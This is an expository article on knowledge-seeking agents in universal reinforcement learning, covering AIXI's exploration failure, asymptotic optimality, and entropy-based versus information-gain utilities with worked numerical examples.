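# Knowledge-seeking agents and exploration by information gain in universal reinforcement learning

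## The setting: an agent that does not know which environment it is in

A knowledge-seeking agent is an idealized agent whose only aim is to learn which environment it is in. The idea comes from universal reinforcement learning, a branch of theoretical computer science concerned with how an agent with unlimited computing power should act when it starts out knowing almost nothing about its environment. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. These agents must choose between exploiting what they already know to collect reward and exploring, which usually means less reward now but may lead to more later. Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist, proposed the first knowledge-seeking agents in 2011, and they do not face this choice because they pursue no reward.

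Nobody can run these agents in full generality. They are models of rational behaviour, not practical algorithms, as Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) emphasize in their survey, *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They are useful because mathematicians can prove results about them, including results about exploration that hold in any computable world.

### Actions, percepts and environments

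Time passes in discrete steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t}$ is the record of all actions and percepts before step $t$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and outgoing data packets, and whose observations are camera and sensor readings. Its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks for a preset goal.

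A policy $\pi$ maps each history to an action or to probabilities over actions. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability of each possible next percept, $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$, given the history so far and the latest action. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every possible history, which is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each percept. The true environment, which the agent is actually in, is written $\mu$.

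Reinforcement learning theory typically assumes that the next percept depends only on the last percept and action, and often that the agent can always return to where it was before. Universal reinforcement learning drops both assumptions. In the environments it allows, a door may lock permanently behind the agent, and a lever may do nothing for a thousand steps and then start producing reward.

The setting also assumes that the true environment belongs to the agent's model class $\mathcal{M}$, the countable set of environments it considers possible. Leike regards this as a weak assumption when $\mathcal{M}$ contains every computable environment, since nothing in current physics suggests that the universe is incomputable. Finally, the setting assumes that the agent is separate from its environment and affects it only through its actions. This holds for a chess program but not for a robot,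 whose computer is part of the physical environment.

### Value and the effective horizon

Over an endless life the sum of rewards may be infinite, so the theory discounts them. A discount function assigns each step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k \geq 0$ such that the total is finite, and $\Gamma_t$ denotes the weight that remains from step $t$ onward. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ is the expected discounted reward from the present on, as a share of the remaining weight:

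$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big)$$

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ scales values to between 0 and 1 at every age. Without this division, the value of every policy would shrink to 0 as the agent aged, and, as *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out, all results about long-run behaviour would be trivially true. The optimal value, $V^{*}_{\nu}$, is the highest that any policy achieves.

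The effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ measures how far ahead the agent needs to look. It is the smallest number of steps that holds all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. Under geometric discounting, where $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ for a constant $\gamma$ below 1, the horizon is constant and therefore bounded. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is 459 steps at every age. Under the discount function $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, the remaining weight is $\Gamma_t = 1/t$, and the same $\varepsilon$ gives a horizon of $99t$ steps, which is 990 steps at age 10 and 99,000 at age 1,000. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, allow for growing horizons partly because people also tend to become less short-sighted with age. Whether the horizon grows matters for exploration, because an experiment shorter than the horizon can miss a reward that the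 agent has reason to care about.

### Weights, the Bayes mixture and AIXI

Before any data arrive, the agent gives each environment in its class a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$. Its overall prediction is the Bayes mixture $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi), the weighted average of what all the environments predict:

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

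After each percept, Bayes's rule computes each environment's posterior weight by multiplying its old weight by $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)\,/\,\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$. Environments that predicted the percept better than the average gain weight, and those that predicted it worse lose weight.

Pressing a button lights a lamp with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.1 in another, and the agent starts with weight 0.5 on each environment. Before the agent presses the button, the mixture assigns probability 0.5 to the lamp lighting. If the lamp lights, the first environment's weight becomes $0.5 \times 0.9/0.5 = 0.9$.

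Two quantities from information theory describe what happened to the weights. Entropy is the average uncertainty of a probability distribution in bits, $-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of exactly 1 bit; weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of about 0.47 bits. The drop of 0.53 bits is the information gain from that one press. KL divergence, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution $p$ is from another distribution $q$:

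$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

It is 0 when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of the distributions. It is about 0.53 bits from the 0.9/0.1 distribution to the even one, and about 0.74 bits in the other direction.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, applies this approach to the largest reasonable class of environments. The class contains every computable environment and, for technical reasons, a few others. The prior favours simple environments. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$ on some fixed universal computer, and the prior weight of $\nu$ is proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long thus gets 1,024 times the weight of one whose shortest program is 20 bits long. AIXI follows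 the policy $\pi$ with the highest value under the mixture, $V^{\pi}_{\xi}$. Neither $K$ nor AIXI is computable.

Whatever policy $\pi$ the agent follows, the difference between $V^{\pi}_{\xi}$ and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ provably tends to 0 with probability 1 along the history that $\pi$ produces. This is because the mixture gives every event at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that the true environment gives it, so its predictions cannot stay wrong forever. In the long run, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy therefore becomes accurate. This result does not cover how well AIXI would have done with actions it never takes.

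### Why AIXI can stop exploring

AIXI plans over all possible futures, including those in which it learns something useful, and explores whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss. Hutter conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally, at least on average, in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter recount that Orseau refuted this conjecture in 2010, because AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments, a problem shared by every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior.

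For example, suppose an agent has two actions, *stay* and *try*. *Stay* always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent assigns weight 0.99 to an environment where *try* always gives a reward of 0, and weight 0.01 to one where *try* always gives a reward of 1. The agent discounts rewards geometrically with $\gamma = 0.9$.

- Staying for ever has value 0.5.
- Trying once in the first environment forfeits 0.5 for one step, which carries a tenth of the remaining weight. The agent then goes back to staying, for a value of 0.45.
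- Trying once in the second environment reveals the better action, and the value is 1.

The expected value of trying is $0.99 \times 0.45 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.4555$, less than the 0.5 from staying, so the agent stays. Staying produces the same percept in both environments, so the weights do not change and the calculation gives the same result at the next step. If the second environment is the true one, the agent earns 0.5 for ever instead of 1. Its estimate of its own value is correct, so nothing it experiences will ever contradict that estimate.

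The agent would try if the second environment had a weight above 1/11, or about 9%. The threshold is lower for a more patient agent. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it falls to 1/101, and the weight in this example is just high enough for the agent to experiment. One experiment is enough to identify the environment here only because the example has two environments. The class of all computable environments also contains worlds where *try* starts to give reward only at step 1,000, at step 1,000,000, or after a long unbroken run of attempts.

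Leike's version of Orseau's proof relies on this. One action gives reward 1/2. The other leads into a corridor of zero rewards that takes up all but $1/t$ of the agent's remaining discounted weight before it returns to the start. Suppose that a Bayesian agent entered the corridor infinitely often. At each entry the true value of its policy is at most $1/t$, and since its estimates become accurate, the value it expects must also approach 0. But that expected value can never fall below $w(\mu)/2$, because the agent could always take the first action forever, and the true environment $\mu$, being deterministic and never contradicted, keeps at least its prior weight $w(\mu)$. So the agent must stop entering the corridor after some step $t_0$. Now consider another computable environment that is identical up to $t_0$ but in which the second action leads to reward 1 from then on. The agent has the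 same history there, so it makes the same choices and stays 1/2 below the optimal value forever. Orseau named this the "good enough effect".

The choice of prior can make matters much worse. Leike constructs a "dogmatic" prior around any computable deterministic policy, such as doing nothing. Each environment in the class has a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy, but pays 0 forever after the first deviation. The dogmatic prior puts nearly all its weight on the twins, so AIXI follows the policy as long as the policy's expected value stays above some small $\varepsilon$. While it does so, no percept can distinguish an environment from its twin, so the twin's weight relative to the original never falls. The prior still counts as open-minded by the usual standard, because it gives every environment positive weight. *AIXIjs* (2017) notes that a Bayesian learner that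 only predicts can overcome any such bias with enough data. An acting agent may never get that data, because its weights, unlike a predictor's, determine which data it sees.

### Weak and strong asymptotic optimality

Stating precisely how AIXI fails requires a standard that an agent with no initial knowledge could conceivably meet. Most candidates are useless in so general a setting. Leike shows that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Optimality under the Bayes mixture depends entirely on the prior. No agent can guarantee a bound on the total reward it loses, because a single early mistake may be permanent. The remaining standard concerns only long-run performance, and Lattimore and Hutter defined two versions of it.

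A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal in $\mathcal{M}$ if, for every environment $\mu$ in $\mathcal{M}$, the shortfall from the best achievable value tends to 0 with probability 1:

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{as } t\to\infty$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the shortfall tends to 0 on average over time, again with probability 1 and for every $\mu$ in $\mathcal{M}$:

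$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\Big) \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{as } n\to\infty$$

Both forms use the history that $\pi$ itself generates in $\mu$. Suppose the shortfall is 1/2 at every step that is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8, ...) and 0 at all others. The first 1,024 steps include eleven powers of two, so the average shortfall is $5.5/1024$, or about 0.005. Over the first 1,048,576 steps it is about 0.00001. The average tends to 0, which satisfies the weak form, but the sequence fails the strong form because the shortfall keeps returning to 1/2. A weakly optimal agent may therefore make infinitely many serious mistakes, provided they become rare enough. In Orseau's environment, AIXI's shortfall is 1/2 at every step after $t_0$, so AIXI satisfies neither form there.

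Either form compares the agent's performance with the best it can still achieve from its current situation. Lattimore and Hutter concede that an agent that has walked into an inescapable "hell" therefore counts as optimal there, since no policy could do better.

The strong form is hard to meet, as an example with two actions shows. Let *up* give a reward of 1/2 and *down* a reward of 0. A run of *down* that takes up a quarter of the remaining discounted weight lowers the policy's value to 3/8 or less, while the optimal value is 1/2. A strongly optimal policy's shortfall must vanish, so there is a step $T$ after which it never makes so long a run. In a second environment, identical until $T$, a run of that length unlocks a reward of 1 for every later *down*. The policy never makes that run, so it earns at most 1/2, while pressing *down* throughout is worth at least 3/4. The strong form requires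 exploration to stop, but a policy that has stopped exploring can miss a later change in the environment.

Lattimore and Hutter concluded that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal across all deterministic computable environments, at least for computable discount functions. Leike later stressed that this holds only for deterministic policies. The qualification matters because Inq, an agent that decides at random when to explore, is strongly asymptotically optimal.

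No computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, because for any such policy there is a computable environment that gives reward 1 exactly when the agent departs from it, so the policy's shortfall is always 1. With the far-sighted discount function $1/(k(k+1))$, Lattimore and Hutter found that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal, since experiments long enough to be informative take up too much of the agent's life. For geometric discounting, they did construct a weakly optimal agent. It mostly acts as if the first environment on its list that fits the history were the true one. At step $n$, with probability $1/n$, it starts a burst of random actions lasting about $\log n$ steps. The bursts become rarer and longer, and the fraction of time they take up tends to zero. Random action is a crude way to explore, and a later agent, BayesExp, uses its bursts to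 do whatever it expects to be most informative.

### Removing the reward

Orseau's own response to the failure of AIXI was more radical than adding exploration to it. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) argued that rewards necessarily come from some "teacher" who defines the task, so an agent like AIXI is not fully autonomous. It proposed an agent halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, a purely passive method that predicts a sequence of symbols and shares AIXI's preference for simple explanations. The proposed agent acts, as AIXI does, but only to explore its world as well as possible.

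A utility function $u$ that measures learning, defined on histories, replaces the reward $r_t$ in the formula for value. The model class, the weights, Bayes's rule and the planning stay the same, but behaviour changes greatly, as the example with *stay* and *try* shows. *Stay* produces a percept that both environments predict with certainty, so the agent learns nothing from it and its utility is zero. *Try* reveals which environment is the true one, which removes all the uncertainty in the weights of 0.99 and 0.01, about 0.08 bits. Forgone reward does not count against this gain, so the agent tries at once, and would do so even if the second environment had a weight of one in a billion.

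Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that for an agent that seeks knowledge, "exploration is exploitation", so the agent faces no dilemma between the two and only has to explore. *AIXIjs* adds a second advantage, which is that knowledge is objective up to the choice of model class and prior, whereas rewards are arbitrary. The dependence on the prior is a considerable qualification, given how a dogmatic prior affects AIXI.

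The conflict disappears for the agent, but not for anyone who wanted a task done. An agent of this kind will light the lamp only while it can still learn something from doing so. We must also define exactly what $u$ should count as learning. Orseau proved that an agent using his first definition is strongly asymptotically optimal with respect to its own goal, for a class of horizon functions. As Orseau acknowledged in the 2013 interview, this definition worked only in deterministic environments, because an agent given a source of pure noise, such as a detuned television, might watch it forever.

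## Three ways to measure what an agent learns

A knowledge-seeking agent needs a utility function that assigns a number to each history, and researchers have proposed three. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA, the entropy-seeking agents, prefer percepts that are improbable under their mixture. KL-KSA, the information-seeking agent, prefers percepts that make it less uncertain about which environment it is in. These preferences nearly coincide in deterministic environments, because a surprising percept always rules out some environment. They differ when environments are stochastic, and only KL-KSA still seeks knowledge there.

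### Seeking improbable percepts

Let $\xi(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})$ be the probability that the mixture gives to all the percepts so far, given the agent's actions. Aslanides and colleagues write the utilities of the entropy-seeking agents as

$$u_{\text{Square}} = -\,\xi(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t}), \qquad u_{\text{Shannon}} = -\log_2 \xi(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})$$

Both are higher for a less probable history. *AIXIjs*, the thesis that accompanies their survey, instead uses only the probability of the latest percept. The two versions rank actions the same way for an agent that looks one step ahead, because its current action doesn't change the probability of the past. The examples below all concern a single step.

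Before acting, the agent does not know which percept it will receive, so it averages the utility over all possible percepts, weighted by the mixture's probabilities. The two agents are named after these averages. Square-KSA's average is $-\sum_e \xi(e)^2$, the negative of a sum of squares. Shannon-KSA's average is $-\sum_e \xi(e)\log_2\xi(e)$, the entropy that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. For $n$ equally likely percepts, these averages are $-1/n$ and $\log_2 n$. Both increase with $n$, so either agent prefers a die with more sides.

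Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA differ in how they treat very rare events. Square-KSA's utility cannot rise above 0, so a one-in-a-thousand percept (−0.001) is worth almost the same to it as a one-in-a-million percept (−0.000001). Shannon-KSA's utility has no upper limit, and the same two percepts give it about 10 and 20 bits. The two agents can therefore choose different actions. Suppose one action tosses a fair coin, while another shows a blank screen with probability 0.75 and otherwise one of 1,024 equally likely pictures. Square-KSA prefers the coin, with an expected utility of −0.5 against about −0.56, while Shannon-KSA prefers the screen, with about 3.3 bits against 1.

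### Seeking information about the environment

KL-KSA's measure, information gain, is older than universal reinforcement learning. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1956 as a way to compare experiments. It is the scientist's uncertainty about some unknown quantity before an experiment minus the average uncertainty that will remain afterwards. In 1995 Jan Storck, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber used information gain as the reward for a reinforcement learner in environments with random outcomes. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) extended the idea to any countable class of such environments, including the class of all computable ones. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), which compares several motivations that need no external reward, puts the 1995 learner and KL-KSA in the same family.

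The utility is the fall in the entropy of the agent's weights:

$$u_{\text{KL}} = \mathrm{Ent}\big(w(\cdot\mid h_{<t})\big) - \mathrm{Ent}\big(w(\cdot\mid h_{1:t})\big)$$

The agent's past fixes the first term before it acts, so the agent can only try to make the second term small. The second term would reach 0 if a single environment held all the weight. *AIXIjs* notes that this cannot happen in a rich class, because some environments agree on everything the agent has seen so far. For example, what the agent has seen cannot distinguish an environment where emeralds are always green from one where they are green until next Tuesday and blue afterwards, and the date of the change can always be set later.

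To choose an action, the agent needs the gain it can expect from it. Write $w(\nu)$ for the weight of environment $\nu$ now and $w(\nu\mid e)$ for its weight after percept $e$. The expected gain is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\mathrm{IG}] = \sum_e \xi(e)\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid e)\log_2 w(\nu\mid e) \;-\; \sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2 w(\nu)$$

Bayes's rule makes $\xi(e)\,w(\nu\mid e)$ equal to $w(\nu)\,\nu(e)$, which lets us rewrite the first sum as an average over environments. Each environment's probabilities $\nu(e)$ add up to 1, so we can bring the second sum inside the same average:

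$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\mathrm{IG}] = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_e \nu(e)\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid e)}{w(\nu)} = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_e \nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)} = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu,\xi)$$

The middle step uses Bayes's rule again, since the ratio of new weight to old is $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$. The expected gain is therefore the KL divergence of each environment's prediction from the mixture's, averaged with the agent's weights, so an action is informative to the extent that the environments disagree about its result.

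In the lamp example, the lamp lights with probability 0.9 in the bright environment and 0.1 in the dim one. After the agent has seen the lamp light, the weights of the bright and dim environments are 0.9 and 0.1, and the mixture assigns probability 0.82 to the lamp lighting again. The bright environment's prediction diverges from the mixture's by 0.036 bits and the dim environment's by 1.786 bits. The expected gain from another press is $0.9 \times 0.036 + 0.1 \times 1.786$, or about 0.211 bits. Roughly 85% of this comes from the dim environment, which the agent considers improbable, because its prediction is so far from the mixture's.

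This formula uses the weights the agent holds *before* the percept arrives. Aslanides and colleagues print it with the weights held afterwards, apparently by mistake, since the derivation in *AIXIjs* uses the earlier ones. The printed version gives 0.057 bits if the lamp lights and 0.911 bits if it stays dark, and neither is the expected gain. It also can't be used for planning, because the agent has to choose its action before it knows the percept.

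The same identity holds for plans of several steps, with strings of percepts in place of single ones. Leike defines the information-seeking value of a policy this way, up to some finite horizon. Planning ahead lets the agent value an action that teaches it nothing in itself but lets it learn more later, such as fetching the key to a locked room.

### Uncertainty and noise

The mixture can find a percept unpredictable for two reasons. The agent may be unsure which environment it is in, or the environments themselves may be noisy. *AIXIjs* and the survey point this out informally, and a short calculation makes it exact. Start from the entropy of the mixture's prediction, and replace the $\xi(e)$ outside the logarithm with the weighted average it stands for:

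$$\mathrm{Ent}(\xi) = -\sum_e \xi(e)\log_2\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_e \nu(e)\big(-\log_2\xi(e)\big)$$

Then write $-\log_2\xi(e)$ as $\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)} - \log_2\nu(e)$. The sum splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\xi) \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu,\xi)}_{\text{expected information gain}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{Ent}(\nu)}_{\text{average noise}}$$

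Shannon-KSA maximizes the left side, and KL-KSA maximizes only the first term on the right. For the lamp with even weights, the entropy of 1 bit consists of 0.531 bits of expected gain and 0.469 bits of noise.

The following table gives the expected utilities of an agent that considers two environments equally likely and can choose among four actions. "Test" is an experiment that always has one result in one environment and a different result in the other.

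| Action | Square-KSA | Shannon-KSA (bits) | Average noise (bits) | KL-KSA (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at a wall that is white in both environments | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Press the lamp's button | −0.5 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Run the test | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Throw a fair four-sided die | −0.25 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA throw the die, while KL-KSA runs the test. The two entropy-seeking agents are also indifferent between the test, which fully resolves the question, and the button, which resolves about half of it on average.

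Planning further ahead does not help the entropy-seekers. A Shannon-KSA that plans 100 steps ahead expects 200 bits from throwing the die every time, and 199 bits if it gives up one throw to run the test. The test has no entropy left after the agent runs it, while every throw of the die provides 2 bits. The agent therefore never finds out which environment it is in, although running the test once would be enough. In the simulations in *AIXIjs*, both entropy-seekers behave much like this when their grid contains a noisy tile.

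A source of noise distracts the agent immediately only if it has more entropy than the best available experiment. The detuned television easily has enough, since its pictures come from a very large set. Once the agent has learned most of what it can, a much weaker source is enough. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, but that entropy never decreases, whereas the gain from experiments usually does.

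*AIXIjs* compares Shannon-KSA to the curiosity that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, which rewards an agent for progress in compressing its observations. The comparison seems to fit KL-KSA better. Observing more pure noise doesn't help an agent compress it, so Schmidhuber's agent would soon stop getting reward from noise, while Shannon-KSA never stops.

### Why entropy-seeking works in deterministic worlds

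If every environment in the class is deterministic, each one predicts its next percept with certainty, so the noise term is 0. The entropy of the mixture's prediction then equals the expected information gain. As Leike notes, the entropy-seeking and information-seeking values coincide in such a class, so Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA are the same agent.

Square-KSA's preferences remain slightly different. In a deterministic class, the mixture's probability for a percept is the total weight of the environments that predict it, so Square-KSA prefers actions whose possible percepts divide the weight into many small parts. Its expected utility is at its minimum of −1 when all the environments predict the same percept and there is nothing to learn. It may run experiments in a different order from Shannon-KSA, but both agents always rank an action with a certain result below one that could teach them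 something.

Deterministic environments also limit total surprise. The true environment $\mu$ assigns the actual percepts probability 1, so the mixture assigns them at least $w(\mu)$, however long the history. Shannon-KSA's total surprise over its lifetime is therefore at most $\log_2 (1/w(\mu))$ bits. If the true environment starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the agent can get at most 10 bits of surprise, and each surprise eliminates environments. Five throws of a fair four-sided die would also produce 10 bits of surprise, but without eliminating any environments.

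Orseau proved strong asymptotic optimality for this deterministic setting. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states the result for Shannon-KSA in the class of all deterministic computable environments, and *AIXIjs* states it for Square-KSA as well. Optimality here means that the agent's shortfall in its own utility, rather than in reward, tends to 0.

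AIXI has no such guarantee for reward, because it can settle for a familiar action whose reward is good enough. An entropy-seeker gets the lowest possible utility from an action whose result is certain, so it keeps experimenting until no experiment within its horizon is expected to give more. It may never become certain which environment it is in, because an optimal agent can ignore differences between environments that no remaining action can reveal. KL-KSA's guarantees also cover stochastic environments.

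### What a single percept is worth

So far the gain has been an average over the percepts that might arrive. We can also ask how much the agent learned from the percept that did arrive, and the literature uses two different answers. Aslanides and colleagues and Leike take the fall in the entropy of the weights, as in the definition of $u_{\text{KL}}$ above. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, take the KL divergence of the new weights from the old:

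$$\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid e)\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid e)}{w(\nu)}$$

The lamp example shows that the entropy and KL measures can differ even in sign. The agent gives the bright environment a weight of 0.9 and the dim one 0.1. It presses the button, and the lamp stays dark. This had probability 0.1 in the bright environment and 0.9 in the dim one, so the weights return to 0.5 and 0.5. The agent is now less certain, and the entropy of its weights has risen by 0.531 bits, so it has lost information by the entropy measure. It has still gained 0.737 bits by the KL measure, because its weights have moved a long way.

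| Result | Probability | Fall in entropy (bits) | KL of new weights from old (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp lights | 0.82 | 0.374 | 0.096 |
| Lamp stays dark | 0.18 | −0.531 | 0.737 |
| Average | | 0.211 | 0.211 |

The averages agree because the agent's weights do not change on average. If the lamp lights, the bright environment's weight rises to 0.988, and if not, it drops to 0.5. The expected weight is $0.82 \times 0.988 + 0.18 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, which is the present weight. This holds for every environment in every class, so the average of the KL measure reduces to the old entropy minus the average new entropy.

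KL-KSA behaves identically under either definition because it plans with averages, which are the same for both. The choice matters when measuring learning along one particular history. Suppose the agent starts with even weights, sees the lamp light and then sees it stay dark. Its weights are back where they began. The falls in entropy are 0.531 and −0.531 bits, which add up to 0, and that seems right for an agent whose weights have not changed overall. The KL gains are 0.531 and 0.737 bits, which add up to 1.268. On the other hand, the KL measure is never negative, so it does not penalize an agent for discovering that it was overconfident. Cohen and colleagues rely on this nonnegativity in several steps of their proofs.

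A surprising percept can also increase what the agent expects to learn later. After the dark lamp, the expected gain from the next press rises from 0.211 to 0.531 bits. Leike points out that there is no limit on how much the information-seeking value can change in one step, whereas the corresponding change for a reward-seeking agent lies between 0 and 1.

### A limit on the total

The falls in entropy along a history add up to the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the current weights. Entropy is never negative, so this total cannot exceed the entropy of the prior. An agent that begins with 1,024 equally likely environments can therefore gain at most 10 bits. Since the two measures have the same average, the total KL gain cannot exceed 10 bits on average either.

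This bound limits how often the agent can expect to learn much. If 10 bits are available in total, the agent can expect at most 100 steps at which its expected gain is 0.1 bits or more. So an agent that explores only when the expected gain exceeds some fixed threshold will eventually stop exploring.

The averages here use the mixture's probabilities. In the true environment, which the agent may have considered unlikely, it may keep expecting to gain more information than it does. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, examined this for a learner that predicts without acting. They summed the gains that the learner expects at each step and proved that this sum, averaged over histories from the true environment, is at most the prior's entropy divided by $w(\mu)$. With 1,024 equally likely environments, this bound is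 10,240 bits, and a sharper bound for finite classes with equal weights is about 567 bits. They also constructed a class of this size and kind for which the average sum is more than 33 bits, so it can exceed the prior's entropy of 10 bits. Because these bounds are finite, the expected gain also tends to 0 with probability 1 in the true environment.

The argument works only if the prior has finite entropy, which AIXI's simplicity prior, with weights proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, does not. For any computable list of distinct environments, the simplicity prior gives the $n$-th environment at least as much weight, up to a constant factor, as any computable distribution over the list does. Some computable distributions, such as one with weights proportional to $1/(n(\log n)^2)$, fall off so slowly that their entropy is infinite, so the simplicity prior's entropy is infinite too.

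Cohen and colleagues therefore use a slightly steeper prior, proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$ with a small $\varepsilon > 0$. Each environment contributes its weight times roughly $K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)$ bits to the entropy. The extra factor $2^{-\varepsilon K(\nu)}$ shrinks faster than $K(\nu)$ grows, and the original weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ already have a finite sum, so the entropy is finite. The adjustment makes the agent more sceptical about complex worlds. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long has a weight $2^{100}$ times smaller than before, prior to rescaling the weights to add up to 1. The weight is still positive, as the theorems about long-run behaviour require, but the agent may need much more evidence before it gives that environment substantial weight.

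Another way to keep the values finite is to leave the prior unchanged and limit how much the future counts. Leike uses a finite horizon and mentions discounting as an alternative. Shannon-KSA needs one or the other whatever its prior, because rolling a single die forever would give it infinite value.

### Environments that may stop

Entropy-seeking has a further difficulty, even without dice. No general method can tell whether a program will ever produce its next output, so the class that AIXI uses includes environments that may stop and return no further percepts. In such an environment, the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1, and the rest is the probability that no percept comes. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure. A mixture over these environments is also a semimeasure.

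Leike and Hutter give an example with two equally likely environments, two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and two percepts, 0 and 1. After $\alpha$, one environment returns 0 with probability 0.1 and the other returns 1 with probability 0.1, and otherwise both environments stop. After $\beta$, both return 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise stop, so the agent can learn which environment it is in only by taking $\alpha$.

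The mixture gives each percept probability 0.05 after $\alpha$, so Shannon-KSA's formula yields $-2 \times 0.05 \times \log_2 0.05$, or about 0.432 bits. After $\beta$ it yields $-0.5 \times \log_2 0.5 = 0.5$ bits. Shannon-KSA therefore chooses $\beta$, from which it can learn nothing. Any percept that follows $\beta$ must be 0, but the formula assigns entropy to it because its probability is only 0.5. Both environments determine which percept will come, if one comes at all, so Shannon-KSA fails in the kind of world where entropy-seeking was supposed to work.

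Leike and Hutter fix this by normalizing the mixture, which means dividing each percept's probability by the sum over all percepts. After $\alpha$, the percepts then have probability 0.5 each, so the entropy is 1 bit. After $\beta$, percept 0 has probability 1, so the entropy is 0 bits and the agent now chooses $\alpha$. Normalizing never lowers the probability that the mixture assigns to a history, so the agent's predictions remain as good as before. The normalized prior is also still limit computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, though nobody can tell how close the current estimate is. Leike and Hutter showed that, with a finite horizon, both Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA have limit-computable policies that come arbitrarily close to optimal.

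Treating "nothing comes" as a third percept would not help Shannon-KSA. It would still choose $\beta$, which would have an entropy of 1 bit because percepts stop after it with probability 1/2, while $\alpha$ would have only 0.57 bits. KL-KSA chooses correctly in this example even without normalization. Its expected gain is 0.1 bits for $\alpha$, because the agent has a one-in-ten chance of learning everything, and 0 for $\beta$.

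### Equal predictions, unequal amounts to learn

KL-KSA's utility depends on the weights of individual environments, which is a problem because two agents can make exactly the same predictions with different sets of weights. The entropy-seekers do not have this problem.

Suppose pulling a lever lights either a red or a green lamp, and every later pull lights the same one. We can describe this with a single environment in which the first pull sets the colour at random, or with two environments of weight 0.5 each, one where the lamp is always red and one where it is always green. The mixture distribution over histories is the same in both cases, so Shannon-KSA expects 1 bit from the first pull under either description. KL-KSA expects 0 bits under the first description, where the colour is random, and 1 bit under the second, where the colour reveals which environment the agent is in.

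In an intermediate case, the agent gives a weight of 1/3 to each of the three environments. Its predictions are again the same, and the expected gain from the first pull is 2/3 of a bit. If it sees red, it then gives 2/3 to the always-red environment and 1/3 to the one that chose at random. Those two environments give the same predictions from then on, so no experiment can reduce the agent's remaining 0.92 bits of uncertainty.

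In the universal setting such redundancy is unavoidable, because the class contains mixtures of its own members. Moving weight from a mixture to its components doesn't change any prediction. It therefore doesn't affect AIXI, whose choices depend only on the overall mixture's predictions, but it changes what KL-KSA investigates. Designers of practical systems must also choose what information to count. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* counts information about the parameters of the agent's model, and notes that one could also include information about the quantities that govern the prior over those parameters.

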